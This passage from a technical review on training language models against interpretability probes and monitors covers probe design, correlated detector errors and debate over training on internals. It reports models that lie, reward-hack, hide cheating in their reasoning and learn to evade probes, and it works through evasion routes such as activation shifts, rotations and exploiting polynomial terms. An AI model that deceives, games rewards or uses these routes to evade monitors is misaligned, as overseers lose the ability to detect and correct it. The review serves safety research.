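where k runs from 2 to the chosen degree and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a direction in activation space, and λₖᵣ sets how much the kth power of the activation's component along it counts. A general quadratic term would need a weight for every pair of coordinates, about 8.4 million for an activation of 4,096 numbers. This version needs about 262,000 weights per degree, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe.

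Oldfield and colleagues fit the polynomial one degree at a time and keep the earlier weights fixed. If an operator drops all higher terms, the original linear probe remains. The operator can therefore adjust the capacity after fitting, or compute the higher terms for a text only when the lower ones give an uncertain result.

An attention probe differs mainly in how it combines tokens. Let yⱼ be the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it. The score is

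Σⱼ aⱼ · (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ).

The vector v measures the property of interest, and q determines how much each token counts. A linear probe that averages over tokens weights them all equally, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a long prompt. For example, if a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token harmful request whose tokens each score +50, and every other token scores −1, the average is still −0.99.

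### Accuracy and robustness in recent probes

Kramár and colleagues tested several designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. Their overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Another model rewrote the "adapted" prompts to disguise the request.

| Detector | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adapted prompts missed |
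|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 2.0% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues selected a windowed attention probe for further experiments. It had less than half the overall error of the averaging linear probe, but its advantage on adapted prompts was only five percentage points. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

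The linear probe with a moving average missed far fewer adapted prompts, but it raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its miss rate may be low mostly because it tends to flag anything related to security. Still, the result shows that how a probe combines tokens can matter as much as the shape of its decision boundary.

The gains in *Beyond Linear Probes* are smaller. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). For Gemma-3-27B, F1 on the test set was 88.0% with a linear probe and 88.9% with a degree-five polynomial probe. For the other three models, the gain was between 0.04 and 1.35 points. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on held-out examples from the training set, so the change in data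 mattered far more than the choice of probe.

For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe gained 1.85 points on the held-out training examples and almost nothing on the test set. Some of what it learned with the extra capacity was apparently specific to the training data. Nobody trained a model to evade these polynomial probes, so the results concern accuracy only.

### Errors that extra capacity can introduce

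Extra capacity can prevent some evasions that work against a linear probe. An attention probe makes it harder to hide a harmful passage by adding harmless text. A quadratic probe can flag activations that lie unusually far from the honest examples in any direction, whereas a linear probe rates an activation as safer the farther it moves in the honest direction.

But a flexible boundary can be wrong in more places. Suppose a polynomial probe includes the term −0.01·x⁵, where x is the activation's component along some direction that ranged from −2 to 2 in the training data. Within that range the term changes the score by at most 0.32, so an error in its weight would hardly affect accuracy there. At x = 5 it lowers the score by 31, and at x = 10 by 1,000. A model could pass this probe by moving its activation from x = 2 to x = 5, even if the direction has little to do with deception. Training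 that differentiates through the probe would find this direction, because the term's slope gets steeper as x grows.

More data in the regions where the probe is wrong would help, but it can be expensive. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones, its overall error fell to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much. Oldfield and colleagues expect nonlinear probes to need stronger regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) on small datasets, but they did not test any. For rare behaviours such as the false claims in *AgentDecept*, which has 37 positive examples, even a linear probe has far more weights than positive examples.

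Early stopping can also cancel the benefit of the higher-degree terms. The probe from *Beyond Linear Probes* skips those terms if the linear part already gives a confident "harmless", so a model can avoid them by pushing its linear score low enough.

Experiments that optimize a model against a detector give little reason to expect that more capacity alone will make evasion much harder. The frozen detectors in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed whether they were linear or nonlinear. Wong and colleagues used an attention probe with a nonlinear layer, and their model still learned to evade it. Their early linear probes did worse, but perhaps only because those probes were sensitive to answer length.

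Results in the same study were more encouraging for language-model judges. The more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on labelled coding answers (85.7% and 85.2%), but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor went on to solve 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate, apparently because reasoning made GLM 5.1 more likely to accept comments that justified the cheating.

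### Several linear probes at one layer

Suppose a developer uses K linear probes and raises an alarm if any of them fires. Let each weight vector have length 1, let every pair have cosine c, and suppose that each probe's score has to fall by t. The shortest shift that achieves this points along −(w₁ + … + w_K), because all the probes play the same role. A shift of a times this sum lowers every score by a·(1 + (K − 1)c), so a must equal t/(1 + (K − 1)c). The sum has length √(K(1 + (K − 1)c)), so the shift has length

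t · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)c)).

In the running example, a shift of t = 4 gives deceptive texts the scores that honest texts used to have. The joint shifts, for activations with a typical length of 64, are:

| Cosine between probes | 4 probes | 16 probes | 64 probes | Limit for many probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 | None |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
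| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

As perpendicular probes are added, the distance an activation must move to evade all of them keeps growing. But if the probes have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, even an unlimited number of them makes that distance less than 50% longer than it is for one probe. The ten toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to different samples had an average cosine of 0.25. If evading each one alone required a shift of 4, evading all ten together would require a shift of about 7.

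The activations must also contain enough information to support many perpendicular probes. If a model shifts its deceptive texts by the difference between the two class averages, every linear probe at that layer gives both classes the same average score. The shift needed to remove the separation on all the probes at once is therefore never longer than the distance between the averages. Sixteen perpendicular probes can each separate the classes by 4 only if the averages are at least 16 apart, and then a single probe pointing along the difference would also require a shift of at least 16. The developer could get the same distance with that one probe.

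A longer shift doesn't necessarily take more training steps. The loss in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments sums the probes' penalties, so while every probe is firing, the gradient with respect to the activation is the sum of their weight vectors. If training could move activations directly, a step of size η would lower each score by η·(1 + (K − 1)c). That is η for perpendicular probes, the same as for a single probe, and 8.5η for 16 probes with a cosine of 0.5.

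The formula also assumes that all K probes flag the same text. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen instead fitted all 16 of their probes not to flag harmless tokens, but assigned each harmful token to a single probe that had to flag it. A particular harmful token might then have to evade only that probe, although a shift applied to all texts would still have to evade all 16.

A more basic problem is that the model can rotate its activations and have later weights undo the rotation. Sixteen linear probes measure at most 16 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a rotation can move the concept into the other 4,080, and the model loses no more computation than it would in evading one probe. A frozen nonlinear probe has the same weakness because its inputs would also be rotated.

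Using more probes also causes more false alarms. If each of 16 probes independently flags 2.3% of honest texts, the monitor flags 31% of them. To bring this back to 2.3%, the developer has to raise every threshold until each probe flags about 0.15%.

### Shared errors

When no gradient passes through the probes, distance matters less than how often all of them miss a lie by chance. A single probe in the running example misses 2.3% of lies. If two such probes make independent errors, both miss about one lie in 1,900. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 85.

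If a reinforcement learning run produced 256 outputs per step and all of them were lies, one probe would miss about six per step. Two probes together would miss about three per step if their errors were correlated, and about one every seven steps if their errors were independent. Training can reinforce only the lies that go undetected, so a second probe with independent errors would slow evasion considerably but not prevent it.

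The same reasoning applies to choosing among finished models. In the earlier example, 10% of models were aligned, and a test passed 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Add another test with the same error rates. If each test passes a share p of some group and the results have correlation ρ within that group, both tests pass a share

p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

| Correlation | Misaligned models that pass both | Chance that a model passing both is aligned | Training runs per pass |
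|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 83% | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 63% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% | 5.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between tests nearly doubles the number of misaligned models that get through. Almost all of the damage comes from the tests being correlated on misaligned models. If the tests were independent on aligned models and had a correlation of 0.5 on misaligned ones, the chance of alignment would still be only 62%.

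Adding more tests doesn't help against a shared blind spot. Suppose 5% of misaligned models would pass any test of this kind, and the rest pass each test independently, often enough that 10% of misaligned models pass each test overall. The results of any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.47 among misaligned models. If 10% of all models are aligned and aligned models never fail a test, a model that passes every test has at most a 69% chance of being aligned, however many tests the developer adds.

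### What reward-model ensembles showed

Researchers tried combining several reward models before they tried combining several probes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. As in the OpenAI experiments of 2022, a larger reward model provided the true score.

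In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the true score never declined with the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty. It did decline with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. The ensemble's benefits added to those from larger reward models and more data.

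In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different answers out of the same 16 more than half the time.

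Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs were more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for quality made them too long, because all the ensemble members made the same mistakes.

The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues took their training labels from the same reward model that provided the true score, so any systematic bias in that model's preferences counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements for two of their tasks, and every member of the ensemble could learn the same misleading pattern from those judgements.

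Probes on a single model probably resemble the weaker kind of ensemble, because they all use features from the same pretraining run and researchers often fit them to the same labelled texts. Refitting a nonlinear probe with another random seed does produce a different probe, and Kramár and colleagues found that performance could vary substantially between seeds, but this kind of variation helped less with reward models. To get the stronger kind of ensemble, a developer could run the text through a second, separately pretrained model and fit a probe to its activations, though this would take more compute.

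Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear outputs on one shared network, much like several linear probes on one layer. This achieved a true score similar to that of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small trainable adapters worked better against reward hacking than giving each a separate linear output. It also describes methods that average the weights of several reward models or send different inputs to different specialised parts of one network.

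### Measuring whether detectors share errors

The cosine between two probes is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the standard deviation of activations is ten times as large along one direction as along any perpendicular direction, and two perpendicular probes each have a cosine of 0.3 with that high-variance direction. Most of the variation in both scores then comes from that direction, and the scores have a correlation of 0.90.

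Correlating the scores directly can mislead in the other direction, because two good detectors agree whenever they are both right. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and the errors are independent, the scores still have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. It is more useful to count how often both detectors miss the same labelled example of the bad behaviour. If each detector misses 100 of 1,000 lies, both would miss about 10 of the same lies if their errors were independent, and about 55 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Better detectors require more labelled lies, because two detectors that each miss only 1% would both miss about one lie in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

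Optimization can change the correlation after it has been measured. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. An operator could use growing disagreement as a warning that the model is exploiting one detector. Continued agreement doesn't rule out exploitation, because the model may have found an error that all the detectors share.

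### Which detectors to keep out of training

A developer with several detectors has to decide which to train on and which to keep for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends dividing them so that the two groups fail in different ways. The post covers monitors of a model's written reasoning and other measures of good behaviour.

In the two-test example, using both tests only as filters gives a 90% chance of alignment if their errors are independent. If the developer trains on one test until every model passes it, and the other test still works as before, the chance is 50%. If the evasion carries over, so that half of all misaligned models also pass the other test, the chance falls to 17%. These figures assume that training on the test doesn't make any more models aligned.

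The post quotes an exchange about whether model internals can supply both groups. One commenter argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations, but one who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check. Nanda replies that there are several tools for reading internals. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and if those fail too, activation oracles might still work. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

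The toxicity experiments by Wehner and Fritz are a small test with probes of the same kind. When the loss included one probe, its AUROC fell about three times as much as the held-out probes' AUROC. When training rotated through ten probes, AUROC fell by nearly the same amount for the training probes and the held-out probes. This would fit the idea that a model trained against many similar probes has to find an evasion that also works on the held-out ones, but all the declines were small and the results were noisy.

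Probes at other layers may be better protected. For a given text, the activations at layer 9 depend only on the weights up to that layer, so changes to later weights can't affect a probe there. That may be why Wong and colleagues saw no drift at that layer. A probe between the changed weights and the monitored layer lacks this protection. An early probe can miss concepts the model hasn't computed yet, and it can still misclassify a deceptive text that the model has learned to write in an honest style.

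Changes in activations alone can't affect a detector that reads text. To evade both a text monitor and a probe, a model that lies must therefore write text that passes the monitor and produce activations on that text that pass the probe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to exploit an output monitor or a reasoning monitor alone, but not both together.

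How the developer combines the detectors also matters. Kramár and colleagues screened prompts with their probe and sent only those with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. But prompts with confidently low probe scores never reach Flash, so a prompt that evades the probe by a large enough margin evades both. To avoid this, the developer could also send Flash a random sample of the prompts that the probe passed.

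One proposed experiment would measure how far evasion carries over between detectors by training a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment. Researchers would then measure how much the bad behaviour declined and how much worse the other methods became at detecting what remained. The closest existing result comes from Wong and colleagues, whose held-out judges lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training. Judges given the same prompt are probably more alike than a probe and a judge, so this may be near the upper end of how much evasion carries over. A version with probes would need enough remaining cases of the behaviour to test the other detectors, and these become scarce when training succeeds.

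## When does training on a probe improve behaviour?

Training on a probe has made some models more honest or less harmful and has taught others to evade the probe. Training tends to favour the smallest change to the model that improves the score, so the probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda calls this "a much lower bar" than making the probe impossible to evade.

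### When lying pays

Suppose an honest answer earns a reward h, a lie that the detector catches earns d, and a lie that it misses earns u, where u is greater than h and h is greater than d. Lying earns more than honesty on average only if the share of lies that pass is greater than

(h − d) / (u − d).

At the start of training, the share of lies that pass the detector is 1 minus its recall. If that share is below the break-even point, a model that can't predict which lies will pass does best by being honest. To earn more reward by lying, it has to learn to write lies that pass more often. Meanwhile, training makes lies rarer, so the model has fewer chances to discover the ones that work.

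Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI tested these conditions in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's assistant has information that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks it whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

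The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the data, with an AUROC of 0.993. The experiment modelled a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive reviewers, who check every answer the detector flags. It simulated the labellers' choices with rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if more than two thirds of lies go undetected.

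They then trained models on the simulated choices, either with DPO or with GRPO and a separate reward model. The detector only influenced the labels, so a model could raise its reward only by writing different text. Three of the resulting models gave these results on 100 test questions:

| Training method | Detector recall | Lies that pass at first | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
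| GRPO | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 18% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers on this dataset. In all three runs, fewer than two thirds of lies would have passed the detector at first, so honesty was the better policy for a model that couldn't predict the detector. The GRPO model with 57% recall learned to lie because it found a way to write lies that nearly always passed. GRPO models generally lied in more than 85% of their answers when recall was below roughly 70% to 75%.

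DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of recall. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score best. Cundy and Gleave think DPO models mostly learned how often the labellers preferred lies overall, without learning which lies the detector would miss.

A comparison with random checks shows how much predictable errors matter. At 70% recall, the developer's expensive reviews would cover about 40% of all answers, including those needed to fit the detector. If the reviewers checked a random 40% of answers instead, 60% of lies would pass, which is still below two thirds, and a model would have no pattern to exploit. The detector catches more lies than random checks would, but a model trained with GRPO can learn which lies it misses. Nobody tested random checks, and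 they would work badly if lies were rare, because nearly all the checks would fall on honest answers.

### What makes a detector's mistakes easy to learn

A GRPO model can exploit the detector only if the reward model has learned which lies the detector misses. When the detector's recall is high, the training data contain few undetected lies, so the reward model has few examples to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a stronger reward model directly on the true rewards. Models trained with it became honest only when the detector's recall was about 15 percentage points higher.

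With the stronger reward model, lowering the detector's recall from 88% to 70% raised the share of lies from about 25% to about 90%. The reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole increase. The process may reinforce itself, because once the model produces a kind of lie that the detector misses, training makes that kind more common, which creates more chances to refine it.

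Using larger models could help or hurt. Detectors were more accurate on larger Llama models, with AUROCs rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, but a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn a detector's mistakes. GRPO runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

Cundy and Gleave's detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers to catch more than 99% of lies. These false alarms create extra reviews for the developer and can also affect what the model learns. In a variant where the developer penalized every flagged answer without a review, lying increased again when recall was above 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector. These results are preliminary, and most of the increase came from one model.

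### The KL penalty and the length of training

GRPO usually subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. The best possible policy under this combined reward gives each answer x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so its odds relative to an honest answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β). Suppose the original model writes one undetected lie for every 1,000 honest answers. With β = 0.2, the best policy writes about one for every seven honest answers. With β = 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used, it writes 22 lies for every honest answer.

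In their experiments, a strong KL penalty prevented lying when the detector's recall was around 70%. When the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the smallest values the answers all followed much the same template. At a recall of around 90%, the penalty mattered much less. This fits the formula if the reward model had not learned to recognise undetected lies, because the model being trained would then have gained little by telling them.

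The direction of this effect depends on the original model. Cundy and Gleave's penalty discouraged evasion because it kept the model close to one that was mostly honest, rather than one that often lies. Even an honest original model gives limited protection if a developer must weaken the penalty to get good performance, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β.

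Longer training gives a model more time to learn how to evade a detector. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a reasoning model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) quotes their finding that the penalty initially produced a more capable model without increasing cheating. Later in training, the model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Mowshowitz argues that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than not cheating, so a model learns to work honestly before it learns to evade the monitor.

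If that is right, a developer who stops training early may see only the improvement. But longer training keeps pushing the model toward evasion only if undetected bad behaviour gets more reward than good behaviour, and it did not in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments.

### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., February 2026) reports the best-known case of a probe reward that improved behaviour. Prasad and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has since reproduced the method on its own training platform.

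They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model invents, in Gemma-3-12B. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the factual claims in the model's answers and looked them up on the web. From these labels and others for attempted corrections, they fitted four attention probes:

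| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to a factual claim | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is invented | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction deals with the invented claim | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a correction replaces the claim with a true one | 0.88 |

The localization and classification probes select claims for the model to reconsider. The retraction and correction probes read a frozen copy of the original model and supply the reward. Training lasted 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues expected retractions to be easier to learn than corrections, because a retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and express uncertainty. Training might therefore have favoured retractions, so they added a term that held the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40.

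The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of this came from using the probes after training. While the model writes an answer, the probes can flag a claim and have the model insert a correction into the text, which also makes it invent less in the rest of the answer. The reductions break down as follows:

| Setup | Fewer invented at the start | Fewer after inserted corrections | Corrected or retracted | Total |
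|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, corrections inserted | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| Same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the trained model ended up with a little over a third fewer hallucinations than the original (43% of the starting number remained, compared with 69%). Without any probes running, it hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Even that small drop is a useful sign, because the reward applied to corrections and retractions, not to the claims in the original answer.

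The improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less. The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, and Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini also judged the final hallucination rates, so the gains don't depend on the probes' scores. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so systematic mistakes by Gemini could have gone unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues did also check labels by hand.

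### Did the probes survive?

After training the model, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rate was almost the same whether the probes used activations from the original model or the trained one. The probes that select claims also still worked on the trained model. With inserted corrections, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations.

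These checks are encouraging but limited. The comparison of reward probes used a single training run, and the scores could have shifted even though success rates at choosing corrections were similar. The probes that select claims were never part of the reward, so the fact that they still work is weaker evidence about what happens to a probe when a model is optimized against it.

In Goodfire's account of the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was "far easier" than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this because, as they also point out, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could only learn to write text that scored well.

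The model could still have evaded the probes through its text, but several features of the task reduced the incentive to do so. A good solution was easy to find, since the model could retract a doubtful claim. The reward was also multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so strange text would have lowered it. And unlike an undetected lie in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a false correction that fooled the probe received no more reward than a true one. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could plausibly change the result, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising when training stopped.

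### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

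If the 26% rise applies to the number of cheats, every 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but cheating might have increased even without the penalty.

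Similarly, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) found that penalizing "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

When a penalty applies to written reasoning, reinforcement learning can directly make a sentence about cheating less likely, because the model samples that text. The model can often leave out the sentence and still write the same solution. But to evade a probe on a given text, the model has to change its activations, which a policy gradient does only as a side effect. Those activations also help produce the answer, so changing them may interfere with the task.

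This advantage has limits. A model may need to write down its reasoning when a task is hard, and Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon can often evade monitors of its reasoning but performs worse on hard tasks when it does so. Putting the probe in the loss also removes the advantage.

Probes are also easier to repair than monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A developer can often refit a probe, but no new monitor can recover a plan that the reasoning doesn't mention.

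### Should developers train on probes at all?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or what an interpretability tool finds in that process. Developers can use these tools to detect misbehaviour, but training on them teaches the model to evade them. Mowshowitz adds that developers have an incentive to break this rule because they see the improvement immediately, while other people may bear much of the later harm.

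The rule is useful because developers can follow it without predicting when evasion will occur, but it may not protect the tools completely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training only on outputs can make written reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

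A strict version of the rule is also hard to follow. Mowshowitz thinks there is some optimization pressure whenever a monitor's findings are used in a way that affects a model. That would include fixing a flawed training task after a monitor reveals it. OpenAI raised the same possibility but had found no evidence of harm from it. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Google uses its monitors' findings to make its training environments more secure but avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal.

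Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a less restrictive rule. Developers may train on some measure of good behaviour, including one based on the model's internals, as long as they keep another measure for validation and never train on it or anything remotely similar. All alignment training has to optimize some imperfect measure, so the priority is keeping an independent check. It is hard to decide what counts as similar, since two detectors can share blind spots that show up only after training.

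Nanda argues for more research before anyone settles on a rule. Developers might be able to use internals to specify goals that are hard to define from outputs, such as having a model do the right thing for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being watched. Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training on probes, because current lie detectors are not reliable enough and developers have only begun to use interpretability in audits.

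A critic in the discussion thinks the burden of proof is the wrong way round. If a method seems to stop cheating, companies will probably use it unless someone shows that it also hides cheating, and by then they may not have a detector they can trust. Nanda agrees that finding out whether a method hides bad behaviour is a high priority, but replies that this is fairly easy research that outsiders could do. Showing that the damaged tool was important would be harder.

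They also disagreed about how soon this could matter. Nanda expected the engineering work to deter leading companies unless the gains were large. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this would be much easier than differentiating through the probe.

A 2026 review takes a position close to Kokotajlo's and adds conditions based on experiments. It argues that the case for training on internals is strongest when no gradient passes through the probe, the model can easily find an honest solution, the KL and detector penalties are large, and the developer keeps independent measures for validation. In one set of experiments it describes, large enough penalties made all four models honest, and they passed as many programming tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

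The review also says that probes are safer to train on than monitors of written reasoning, partly because developers can hold back probes fitted to other data or layers. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how strongly the errors of such probes are related. *Features as Rewards*, for example, kept its localization and classification probes out of the reward, but they have the same design as the reward probes and read the same model, so they might not satisfy Kokotajlo's requirement. Gemini's web searches are a more independent check, but developers can't use them to check whether a model is lying about its own intentions.
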